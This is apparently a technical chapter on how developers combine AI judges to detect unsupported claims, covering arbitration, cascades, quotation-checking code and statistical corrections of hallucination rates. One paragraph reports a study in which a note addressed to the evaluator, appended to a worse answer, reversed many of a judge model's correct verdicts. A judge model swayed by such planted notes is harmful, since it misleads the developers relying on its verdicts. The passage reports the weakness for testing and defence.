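A three-way vote requires three verdicts on every claim, even when the first two have already settled the result. A developer can instead request another verdict only when it could change the outcome. In arbitration, two judges assess every claim and a third assesses only those on which they disagree, which gives the same verdicts as a vote for less money. In a cascade, one judge assesses every claim and another assesses those the first is unsure about. Cascades can also be more accurate than a vote, though their published gains are partly due to how researchers chose the settings. A developer can also make a judge quote the text behind its verdict and use ordinary code to check the quotation against the source. The code catches invented quotations but can't determine whether a genuine one supports the claim.

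### Arbitration

*DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) uses a form of arbitration taken from human annotation, where a third expert often settles disagreements between two annotators. In the paper's test, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B each judged whether an answer matched a reference answer, and GPT-3.5 Turbo decided the cases where they disagreed.

With yes-or-no verdicts, the result is always the same as in a vote of all three judges. If the first two verdicts agree, they already form a majority. If they differ, the third must match one of them, and those two form the majority. With three possible verdicts, the judges may return three different ones, but then a full vote has no majority either, and the same tie-breaking rule gives the same result. This assumes that the third judge gets the same prompt as it would in a full vote. If the prompt also includes the other two verdicts, the third verdict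 may be different.

Write c₁, c₂ and c₃ for the price of a verdict from each judge, and d for the share of claims on which the first two disagree. Then

cost of a vote = c₁ + c₂ + c₃

cost of arbitration = c₁ + c₂ + d × c₃

In the experiment by Badshah and Sajjad, d reached 20.3 percent on trivia questions and 44.3 percent on questions that included recent events, so even in the worst case arbitration avoided more than half of the calls to the third judge. The saving is largest when the most expensive judge comes third and the first two rarely disagree. In Microsoft's Office Comprehension Benchmark, GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 11.1 percent of verdicts. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro only to settle those disagreements would have produced the same scores with 89 percent fewer calls to it.

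Arbitration can't be more accurate than the majority vote it replaces. The arbitrated verdicts in *DAFE* agreed with people better than any single judge's did. On Llama's answers to HotpotQA questions, for example, Cohen's kappa was 0.953, against 0.899 for the best single judge. But a majority vote of the same three judges would have scored the same. If the first two judges make the same mistake, the third isn't run on that claim. The developer then can't tell whether the third verdict would have differed, and so can't use a minority veto of the kind that worked better than a majority for Jain and colleagues.

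### Decision models as first judges

A cascade needs a first judge that is cheap to run and whose stated confidence is lower when it is wrong. Many developers now use decision models for this. TypeSafe introduced one called Jev in September 2026, and others soon followed. A decision model reads the text and the question once and returns a probability for each permitted verdict. Because it writes nothing else, it can't write out the steps of a calculation.

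Jev is fast and cheap. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 0.15 seconds per judgement and a price of 4.4 cents per thousand judgements, compared with 1.89 seconds and $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models also judged 3,000 HaluEval answers with the evidence supplied. Jev missed 19.9 percent of the hallucinated answers and GPT-6 Astra missed 20.4 percent, with false alarm rates of 5.6 and 2.9 percent respectively. Jev did much worse on tasks where a judge has to derive the verdict rather than find it in the text, trailing GPT-6 Astra by 28 points on logic puzzles.

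Decision models differ widely in accuracy and in how easily they can be manipulated. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, had 14 of them choose the better of two answers on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, and their accuracy ranged from 66.6 to 84.6 percent. He also added a note addressed to the evaluator at the end of the worse answer. The note reversed none of one model's correct verdicts but 49 percent of another's. A developer whose system checks text from outside sources should test for this weakness before relying on a decision model.

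### Five decision models and GPT-6 Sol

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared five decision models with GPT-6 Sol, a general language model, on 9,852 items from six datasets. The items cover five kinds of error, in which an answer contradicts known facts, invents facts, departs from a supplied source, contradicts itself or ignores instructions. GPT-6 Sol had to return a verdict and a probability without an explanation, so the test doesn't show how well it could do if it wrote out its reasoning.

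Only the items about whether an answer departs from its source measure support as defined here. These items are 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, of which 943 have at least one marked hallucination. The table gives the results in percent and the price of checking all the answers.

| Checker | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5 | 3.2 | 82.7 | $0.09 |
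| Jev | 20.6 | 14.4 | 82.5 | $0.22 |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 41 | 7 | 75.8 | $0.18 |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 60 | 3 | 68.2 | $1.09 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 2 | 70 | 64.0 | $0.44 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9 | 28.8 | 82.7 | $10.97 |

Perplexity Decider and Jev matched GPT-6 Sol in balanced accuracy, but a developer would notice a large difference in use. In 1,000 answers, 100 of them unsupported, Perplexity Decider would miss about 32 unsupported answers and wrongly flag 29 supported ones, while GPT-6 Sol would miss 6 and wrongly flag 259. Some of GPT-6 Sol's apparent false alarms may be correct, since Yu and colleagues found hallucinations that RAGTruth's annotators had overlooked.

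The tie also depends on which models wrote the answers. On answers by Llama 2 models, Perplexity Decider had a balanced accuracy of 85 percent and GPT-6 Sol 78 percent. On answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Perplexity Decider had 54 percent, barely better than chance, and GPT-6 Sol 80 percent. One likely reason is that Perplexity Decider often misses isolated errors. It flagged 96 percent of the answers with three or more marked hallucinations but only 57 percent of those with one, while GPT-6 Sol flagged 91 percent of those with one. A product built on a strong model will mostly produce answers of the kind Perplexity Decider handles badly, so its average on RAGTruth probably overstates how well it would do there.

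On the other kinds of error, the best decision model was slightly ahead of GPT-6 Sol for invented facts, but behind it by 3 points for contradictions of known facts, 4 for self-contradiction and 8 for ignored instructions.

Liu and colleagues then combined the three most accurate decision models for each kind of error. On the RAGTruth answers these were Perplexity Decider, Jev and d1, and their majority vote was less accurate than Perplexity Decider alone. Given the error rates in the table, the vote would have reached a balanced accuracy of about 88 percent if the three had erred independently. Their errors evidently overlap, as the judges' errors did in Kohli's experiment. Perplexity Decider and d1 both tend to miss hallucinations, so they can outvote Jev when it catches one. Arbitration gave the same verdicts as the vote at about half the cost.

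### When a cascade is more accurate than its members

In a cascade, the first judge's verdict stands if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise the second judge decides. The two judges' results on the claims that the first judge keeps determine whether the cascade is more accurate than the second judge alone:

gain over the second judge = share of all claims that are kept and only the first judge gets right − share that are kept and only the second gets right

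Likewise, a cascade improves on the first judge only if the second judge is better on the claims passed to it. A cascade therefore beats both judges only if each is better than the other on the claims it decides.

Li and colleagues' figures show how a cascade would work with Jev first and GPT-6 Astra second. Of 4,850 items, 3,000 were the HaluEval answers and the rest were comparisons of two answers. Jev's confidence was at least 90 percent on 3,744 items, and on these Jev was right 94.7 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94.4 percent. On the other 1,106, Jev was right 67.7 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 75.0 percent. A cascade that sent only those 1,106 items to GPT-6 Astra would be right on 90.2 percent of all items, compared with 88.5 percent for Jev alone and 90.0 percent for GPT-6 Astra alone. Nearly all of the benefit over using GPT-6 Astra alone is the lower price, because GPT-6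 Astra would judge only 23 percent of the items.

Liu and colleagues' cascade contains only decision models, with the most accurate first. On the RAGTruth answers, Perplexity Decider passed the 20 percent it was least confident about to Jev, and d1 was never needed. Balanced accuracy rose to 84.6 percent, about 2 points above both Perplexity Decider and GPT-6 Sol, at 1.25 percent of GPT-6 Sol's cost. Jev misses fewer hallucinations than Perplexity Decider, which may be why using it on the doubtful answers helps. The published results don't separate misses from false alarms, so a developer can't tell which fell.

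Part of the gain comes from how Liu and colleagues set the deferral rates, the shares of items that the first and second models pass on. They tried six rates from 0 to 50 percent for each model, or 36 combinations, and reported the accuracy of the best one on the same answers they had used to choose it. As with the prompts for FACTS Grounding, this tends to overstate the winner's accuracy, because the highest of 36 scores is probably due in part to luck.

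To estimate the effect, Liu and colleagues also chose the rates on four fifths of the answers and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested every answer. Balanced accuracy fell only from 84.6 to 84.2 percent. The lead over Perplexity Decider remained statistically clear, at 1.6 points (95 percent interval 0.4 to 2.8). The lead over GPT-6 Sol was also 1.6 points, but its interval now ran from −0.1 to 3.2, so the two may be equally accurate. Even these results are somewhat optimistic, because the team had used all the answers to choose the three models and their order.

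The best settings depended on the kind of error. For invented facts, the best cascade started with GPT-6 Luna, the least accurate of the five models on RAGTruth. For self-contradiction, every cascade did worse than Perplexity Decider alone, which scored 4 points below GPT-6 Sol.

A stricter test fixes the threshold before anyone sees the results. Li and colleagues did this for 1,610 comparisons of two answers. Jev passed 31 percent of them to GPT-6 Astra, and the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41 percent as much. On two harder sets, where Jev alone was 14 points behind, the cascade matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, but Jev passed 74 percent of the comparisons to it and the cascade saved only a quarter of the price. For each of these sets, the team chose the threshold from 100 labelled items, using a cautious estimate of accuracy rather than the most likely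 one. In their simulations, this rule reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45 percent to about 5 percent.

A cascade also fails if the first judge is confident when it is wrong. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol was at least 90 percent confident in 88 percent of its verdicts and in 69 percent of its wrong ones, so it would keep most of its mistakes if it came first. Four of the five decision models were that confident in only 10 to 30 percent of their wrong verdicts. *General Decision Models* (2026) likewise reports that the strongest decision models are better calibrated than every generative language model in its comparison, meaning that their stated probabilities are closer to how often they are right.

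### Errors that the second judge repeats

Good confidence scores are not enough if the second judge makes the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied judges that grade texts against a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether an essay's grammar is good. They used nine sets of human-labelled judgements, 5,003 in total, on texts such as chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies. The first judge was either Jev or Perplexity Decider, and the second was GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

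Seven of the sets mostly use ratings on a scale. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of these, 84 in all, and compared them with the answers of the three language models. Of the 252 language model answers, 242 (96 percent) were the same wrong answer as Jev's. If the errors had been independent, about 50 percent would have matched, based on how often each language model gave that answer on other texts with the same criterion and correct rating. For Perplexity Decider, 87 percent matched, compared with 48 percent expected under independence.

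Because of these shared errors, the cascades could gain little accuracy. With thresholds chosen on one half of each set and tested on the other, cascades that started with Jev were less accurate than the best single judge on six of the nine sets, and their largest gain was 1.5 points. Repeating the experiment with more reasoning or with whole rubrics in one prompt, and choosing thresholds on the test items themselves, never raised the gain above 2.7 points. More expensive language models, used as second judges, repeated most of the same errors. But on seven sets, a cascade matched the best language model at less than half the cost.

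Contested labels may account for some of the overlap. In the sets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. Whether a source supports a claim is usually less subjective than how good an essay is, so errors on support may overlap less. On the RAGTruth answers, Perplexity Decider and GPT-6 Sol were both wrong on only 4 percent, largely because one tends to miss errors and the other to raise false alarms. That makes them a promising pair for a cascade, but Liu and colleagues did not test one. A developer can check a pair of judges with a few hundred labelled claims. Among the claims where the first judge is unsure, the developer counts how often the second corrects a wrong verdict and how often it overturns a right one.

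### What code can check

Some questions about an answer don't need a judge. If an answer cites passage 7 or a particular court decision, a program can look up whether it exists. If a judge quotes the source, a program can search for the quotation. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical rule. The quotation must have at least two words and eight characters and occur as one unbroken stretch of the cited passage. Differences in spacing and in the style of quotation marks and dashes are ignored. Such checks take very little computation and give the same result every time.

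A program can also look for an answer's numbers and dates in the source. In the drug trial example, this catches claim (e), that the trial enrolled 421 patients, because 421 isn't in the passage. But it would also flag the correct claim that 5.3 percent of the drug group had a stroke, unless the program can calculate that figure by dividing 11 by 206. And because it doesn't check what a number describes, it would pass "23 patients on the drug had a stroke", although those 23 patients were in the placebo group.

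Genuine quotations have the same limitation. A judge could support claim (d), that the drug prevents strokes, by accurately quoting the sentence about 11 and 23 strokes, but that sentence isn't enough to establish the claim. In the children's story, "And the tree was happy" is also an exact quotation, but the next sentence contradicts it. A quotation may also come from a report on another trial. A failed search is therefore good evidence that a quotation is invented or altered, but after a successful search, someone still has to judge what the words show.

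Evidence checks written as code can reject good evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues required the claim to state the period of any numerical comparison, since a figure for one year doesn't refute a claim about another. One claim was that tourism makes up 24 percent of Kenya's GDP, and the evidence gave 10, 10.9 and 8.2 percent. Three different judges correctly called the claim refuted, but the code rejected the evidence because the claim mentions no year. Across the experiment, rules of this kind blocked 6 to 15 percent of the proposed findings.

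### Quotations, votes and larger judges on identical evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues compared three ways of using more computing time on a claim: calling a judge several times, switching to a larger judge, and adding a procedure based on quotations. They used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, the fact-checking collection in Xu's experiment. Fact-checkers had labelled 105 as supported, 105 as refuted, 45 as lacking enough evidence and 45 as conflicting. They gave every method the same evidence for a claim, usually eight short passages. Some passages were the annotators' notes on that claim, and the rest were notes on other claims with similar wording.

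The quotation procedure, which they call a Tribunal, has five steps:

1. Two separate calls to a language model propose findings for or against the claim, each with quotations.
2. Code discards any quotation that it can't find in the cited passage.
3. Another call, the auditor, reads the remaining quotations and decides whether they show that the claim is true, false or neither. It isn't told what the proposer thought they showed.
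4. Code accepts a finding only if the auditor and the proposer agree and no rule, such as the one about periods, blocks it.
5. Code derives the verdict. If all accepted findings point the same way, that is the verdict, and if they point both ways, the verdict is "conflicting". If code has accepted none, the procedure abstains, which counts as "not enough evidence".

The main model was Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, and the larger model was the 27-billion-parameter version. The team "corrected" a judge by replacing its verdict with the procedure's whenever the procedure reached one, and otherwise kept the judge's own.

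| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| Vote of five calls to the 9B judge | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Quotation procedure alone, 9B | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |
| 9B judge corrected by the procedure | 195 | 20,998 | 157 |
| 27B judge | 156 | 3,824 | 123 |

The vote shuffled the passages before each call and gained 3.3 percentage points over the single call, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 6.7. Correcting the judge gained 3.0 points, with an interval from 0 to 6. The two methods performed about equally well with a similar number of tokens. The correction procedure also records the quotations behind each verdict, which a vote does not. But Pavlíček and colleagues only checked whether the verdicts were right, not whether the quotations justified them. In a small earlier test, they read three verdicts that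 the procedure had corrected and found that two rested on faulty reasoning.

Used alone, the procedure did worse than the judge because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge had right. When it reached a verdict, it was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the judge's verdicts other than "not enough evidence". The procedure also got none of the 45 conflicting claims right, since it almost never accepted findings on both sides. Using it to correct the judge avoided most of these losses, because the judge's verdict stood when the procedure abstained. Correction fixed 16 wrong verdicts but made 7 right ones wrong.

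The larger judge scored lower mainly because it was stricter. It answered "not enough evidence" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller judge, and was right on only 44 of the 105 supported claims, compared with 72. When it did decide, it was right 81 percent of the time, slightly more often than the smaller judge. One claim named two men who had each received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but called the men only "the pair". The smaller judge accepted the claim, but the larger one did not, because the names were missing.

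The larger judge's reading is defensible for a check of support, because a reader can't infer the names from that passage alone and the prompt required evidence for the whole claim. The score of 156 therefore partly measures a difference between the judge's standard and the annotators'. The result also doesn't show that larger judges are generally worse, because the team developed the prompt with the 9B model, ran compressed versions of both models and switched off their reasoning.

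The quotation procedure's behavior depended largely on the auditor's model. Changing the size of the proposers' model changed whether the verdict was right on 8 to 10 percent of claims, about as much as shuffling the passages did for the judge. Changing the size of the auditor's model did so on 19 to 20 percent. In effect, the procedure adds a second judge that reads only selected quotations closely and doesn't know what they are meant to prove. Using another developer's model for that judge didn't make it more independent. As single judges, the 27B Qwen model and Google's Gemma 4 31B made more similar errors than the two sizes of Qwen did. The largest gain came from pairing the strict 27B judge with a procedure whose auditor was the more permissive 9B model. This raised the number of correct verdicts from 156 to 186, but the 9B judge alone had also reached 186, in about a sixth of the time.

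### When the evidence is missing

The team also ran the 300 claims with each claim's own annotator notes removed, leaving only the notes written for other claims. A careful checker should nearly always answer "not enough evidence" in this test. The 9B judge gave some other verdict on 43 claims and the 27B judge on 21. The quotation procedure gave some other verdict on 38 claims with the 9B auditor and 25 with the 27B auditor, so requiring a genuine quotation barely reduced the number of such verdicts from the smaller model.

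Most of these verdicts were "refuted", which a support check would count as unsupported anyway. The 9B judge labelled 11 claims as supported and the procedure labelled 13, or about 4 percent each. Some of these may not be errors, since between 63 and 81 percent of all the verdicts reached without the notes matched the fact-checkers' label. They matched either because a passage happened to bear on the claim or because the model had already learned the answer. In a support check, the second case would still be an error.

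A false match can pass every check. In one case, the claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the unrelated notes said that a different statement had come from "a prank website called React 365". Both proposers quoted this note as refuting the claim, code confirmed that the quotation was exact, and the 9B auditor agreed that the claim came from a prank website. The procedure returned "refuted", although the claim and the note had only the number 365 in common. The 27B auditor saw the same quotation and correctly decided that it neither supported nor refuted the claim. If "not enough evidence" is the right answer to every claim in this test, using the 9B procedure to correct the 9B judge lowered the judge's accuracy by 5 points.

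## From verdicts to a hallucination rate: correcting for the checker's errors

Developers often want to use a checker to estimate the share of claims or answers that the sources do not support. The simplest estimate is the share the checker flags, but this leaves out the unsupported ones it misses and includes its false alarms. A developer who knows how often the checker makes each kind of mistake can recover the true rate with a short formula. Estimating those error rates requires human labels, and with some methods the corrected figure is less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

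### The correction formula

Write t for the true rate of unsupported items, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate. The items can be claims or answers, as long as all the rates use the same unit. The checker flags a share 1 − m of the unsupported items and a share f of the supported ones, so

measured rate = t × (1 − m) + (1 − t) × f

Solving for t gives

t = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

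Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. The regression by Jain and colleagues fits the same relation to many judges at once.

Suppose that 5 percent of a product's answers are unsupported. On RAGTruth, GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9 percent of unsupported answers and wrongly flagged 28.8 percent of supported ones, while Perplexity Decider missed 31.5 percent and wrongly flagged 3.2 percent. The table shows what each would report on 1,000 of the product's answers if its error rates were the same there.

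| | GPT-6 Sol | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged among 50 unsupported answers | 47 | 34 |
| Flagged among 950 supported answers | 274 | 30 |
| Measured rate | 32.1% | 6.5% |
| Corrected rate | (0.321 − 0.288) / 0.653 = 5% | (0.065 − 0.032) / 0.653 = 5% |

Perplexity Decider's misses and false alarms cancel when the true hallucination rate is 9.2 percent. It overstates the rate below that point and understates it above. If a product's true hallucination rate fell from 20 to 5 percent, Perplexity Decider would report a smaller drop, from 16.3 to 6.5 percent.

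### When the error rates do not carry over

The formula gives the correct hallucination rate only if the checker's error rates are the same on the product's answers as on the data used to measure those error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the true hallucination rate does not have to be the same in both.

When unsupported answers are rare, a small mistake in the false alarm rate can change the corrected rate a lot. If the developer in the example believed that GPT-6 Sol's false alarm rate was 30.8 percent instead of 28.8, the corrected rate would be 2.0 percent. If the developer believed it was 26.8 percent, the corrected rate would be 7.8 percent. A two-point mistake in the miss rate would change the result by less than 0.2 points, because the product has 19 supported answers for every unsupported one.

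If GPT-6 Sol's false alarm rate on this product were 20 percent, it would flag 23.7 percent of the answers, and the formula, which assumes a false alarm rate of 28.8 percent, would give a true rate of −7.8 percent. The developer would notice that error because a rate can't be negative, but an incorrect result of 2 percent would look plausible.

Error rates change between datasets. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol whether answers contradicted known facts, its false alarm rate was 48 percent on one dataset and 12 percent on another. On RAGTruth, Perplexity Decider missed 29 percent of the answers with an evident hallucination but 58 percent of those with only subtle ones. If all of a product's hallucinations were subtle and the false alarm rate stayed the same, the formula would give an estimate of 3 percent when the true rate was 5 percent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad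 Judges* (2026) proposes a method that lets the judge's error rates differ between groups of answers.

### Estimating the error rates from human labels

The safest way to measure a checker's error rates for a product is to test it on that product's own answers. People label a random sample of these answers, called a calibration sample, and the checker's mistakes on it give estimates of both rates.

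If the sample isn't random, the developer has to weight each group of answers by its share of all answers. People often label extra answers on which two judges disagree, since these contain more mistakes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports that pooling such a sample without weights would have overstated the checker's miss rate about threefold.

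The corrected rate is uncertain both because the checker saw a limited number of answers and because people labelled a limited number. Write M for the measured rate, N for the number of automatic verdicts, and u and s for the numbers of unsupported and supported answers in the calibration sample. Lee and colleagues use the approximation

variance of t = [M(1 − M)/N + t² × m(1 − m)/u + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/s] / (1 − m − f)²

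A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate. Collecting more automatic verdicts shrinks only the first term of the variance. A poor checker widens the interval because the divisor shrinks as 1 − m − f approaches 0, its value for a checker that guesses.

Suppose people label 400 random answers from the example product and find 20 unsupported, while the checker judges 10,000 others. The corrected rate is then 5 percent, plus or minus 3.1 points with Perplexity Decider and 6.8 points with GPT-6 Sol. The human labels alone also give 5 percent, with a margin of only 2.1 points. The corrected rate is less precise because the correction uses the labels only to estimate the checker's error rates, even though the labeled answers are a random sample that could also be used to estimate the product's rate directly.

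Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the correction beats human labels alone. Under their large-sample condition, the correction would never beat human labels alone with GPT-6 Sol's error rates, and would do so with Perplexity Decider's only if the true rate were between about 20 and 37 percent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark. When GPT-4.1-mini judged the Chatbot Arena pairs, Lee and colleagues' 95 percent intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99 percent of trials, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

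Some evaluations report corrected rates. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, uses the formula and calculates the uncertainty by resampling both its labelled data and its test results. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability in UK Police Incident Logs* (2026) makes a similar correction by simulation, using 250 human-reviewed passages. The share of incidents in its "uncertain" category fell from 17.3 to 5.7 percent, but the intervals for rare categories remained wide.

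### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines the two sources of information better. It starts from the checker's measured rate on the unlabelled answers and corrects it by the average difference between people and checker on the labelled ones:

estimate = measured rate on the unlabelled answers + (human rate − measured rate, both on the labelled sample)

If Perplexity Decider flags 6.5 percent of the unlabelled answers and 7.0 percent of the labelled ones, and people find 5.5 percent of the labelled ones unsupported, the estimated hallucination rate is 6.5 + (5.5 − 7.0) = 5.0 percent. The developer doesn't need to estimate the checker's miss and false alarm rates separately.

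A tuned version adds a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the checker:

estimate = human rate on the labelled sample + λ × (measured rate on the unlabelled answers − measured rate on the labelled sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic version, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the checker's verdicts. The best λ depends on how closely the verdicts follow the human labels. The table gives approximate 95 percent margins, in percentage points, for the example with 400 labels and 10,000 other answers.

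| Method | Perplexity Decider | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.1 | ±2.1 |
| Correction formula | ±3.1 | ±6.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic | ±2.2 | ±4.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±1.8 | ±2.0 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples, the basic version is always more precise than the correction formula. They also prove that for yes-or-no verdicts, the tuned version reaches the best precision possible without further assumptions.

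The correction formula is still useful when the labelled collection has a different share of unsupported answers from the set being measured. Suppose half of the answers in an older labelled collection are unsupported. With Perplexity Decider, basic prediction-powered inference would add the 14-point gap between people and checker on that collection to the measured 6.5 percent, and return about 21 percent instead of the correct 5. The formula would still return 5 percent if the checker's error rates were the same on both sets of answers. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice for a developer with a fresh random sample, while a developer with only an old collection has to use the formula and assume that the error rates are the same on the new answers.

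### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how far any such method can reduce the need for human labels. Even with unlimited automatic verdicts, the labels can do the work of at most this many times their number:

savings factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's verdicts. In the example, ρ² is 0.33 for Perplexity Decider and 0.09 for GPT-6 Sol. So 400 labels combined with Perplexity Decider's verdicts give an estimate about as precise as 600 labels alone, while with GPT-6 Sol's verdicts they match only about 440. The two judges have the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-6 Sol's many false alarms weaken its correlation with the human labels when errors are rare.

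Their main result is that the factor can't exceed two if the judge agrees with the human labels no more often than the evaluated model's answers are right. The better the model, the more likely this limit is to apply. It applies in the example, where GPT-6 Sol would agree with people on 72 percent of the answers and 95 percent of the answers are supported. High agreement doesn't guarantee savings, since a checker that passed every answer would agree with people 95 percent of the time and save no labels. To save nine labels in ten, a judge can make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, which here means errors on no more than 1 percent of answers.

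Dorner and colleagues also measured the savings on exam questions and chatbot comparisons. The savings factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings, which is a reason to prefer checkers that return probabilities. Even then, the factor stayed below two when the evaluated model was better than the judge.

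They note that larger savings are possible where judging is much easier than the task itself. This may be true of checking a claim against a short passage, because the judge is given the evidence. But the error rates on RAGTruth suggest that current checkers are not yet accurate enough to offer much benefit when unsupported answers are rare.

### Ranking two systems

If a checker has the same miss rate m and false alarm rate f on two systems, and m + f is less than 1, the system with the higher true rate also has the higher measured rate. A developer can then rank the systems without correction, given enough answers. The measured gap will be too small, because it equals the true gap times 1 − m − f. With either checker in the example, a true gap of 4 points would be measured as 2.6 points.

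The ranking can be wrong if the checker's error rates differ between systems. Suppose 5 percent of system A's answers and 4 percent of system B's are unsupported, but B paraphrases more, so Perplexity Decider's false alarm rate is 3.2 percent on A and 5.2 percent on B. The measured rates are then 6.5 percent for A and 7.7 percent for B, which reverses the order. Correcting both with A's error rates widens the false gap, giving 5.0 percent for A and 6.9 percent for B. A judge that favours models from its own family can distort a ranking in the same way.

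*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) found a case of such sensitivity to style. People reviewed 50 outputs that an automatic detector had checked for wrong numbers. Six of the detector's seven false alarms for the most obvious type of error came from one model, which had copied the source's figures correctly but written them in a form such as "$5 million".

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a shared correction can go badly wrong. Mistral Large judged the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology exam questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table gives the estimates of this difference.

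| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The value of 1 − m − f was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and dividing by such small numbers magnified the bias. Only prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead, and it tripled the lead. On mathematics questions, the judge's quality did not clearly differ between the two models, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points when they were practically tied. Fiedler therefore recommends labelling answers from every system compared and publishing the judge's error rates for each, with intervals.

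Without human labels, agreement among judges on which model hallucinates more is weak evidence of how much more it hallucinates. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five judges looked for hallucinations in 200 answers from each of two small models that coach people on dental hygiene. Their flag rates ranged from 3.5 to 39 percent. All five flagged the Qwen model more often, but the gap was 17.5 points with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge and only 1 to 3.5 points with the others, too small to rule out chance. In *ASSERT* (2026), three judges scored the same conversations from three AI systems, and no ranking of the systems held under all three judges.

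### Rate per claim and rate per answer

The same verdicts can also give very different rates depending on the unit. If 2 percent of claims are unsupported and each answer contains 20 claims that fail independently, the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33 percent

A developer could truthfully publish either the rate per claim, 2 percent, or the rate per answer, 33 percent. The choice can also reverse a ranking. A second system whose answers contain five claims each, with 4 percent of claims unsupported, has twice the first system's rate per claim but a lower rate per answer, 18 percent.

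Errors tend to cluster in the same answers, which lowers the rate per answer. Of the 943 hallucinated answers in the RAGTruth test set, 147 had three or more marked passages. If the passages had fallen independently and at the same rate across all 2,675 answers, about 27 answers would have had three or more. In 100 answers of 20 claims each, a rate of 2 percent means 40 unsupported claims. These could affect 40 answers if each were in a different answer, or 10 if every affected answer contained four. A developer should therefore count the affected answers directly instead of calculating their number from the rate per claim.

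Each claim in an answer also adds another chance of a false alarm, as under the lowest-score rule. A developer therefore can't use error rates measured on claims to correct a rate per answer, or error rates measured on answers to correct a rate per claim.

Answer length can also strongly affect a corrected rate. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a retrieval system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. To correct for hallucinations its first checker missed, the team had GPT-5 recheck 50 passed answers from each version of the system, then applied the resulting miss rate to about 2,800 answers. The correction raised one version's hallucination rate from 0.97 percent, the lowest of any version, to 96 percent, the highest. That version wrote the longest answers, and GPT-5 counted any addition missing from the three retrieved passages as unsupported, even if medically sound. The team kept the uncorrected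 rates, saying that the corrected ones measured length rather than faithfulness. Under the definition of support used here, however, GPT-5 was right to flag those additions, so the two figures partly measure different things. A rate per claim would have shown whether the longer answers were less faithful or just contained more claims for GPT-5 to reject.
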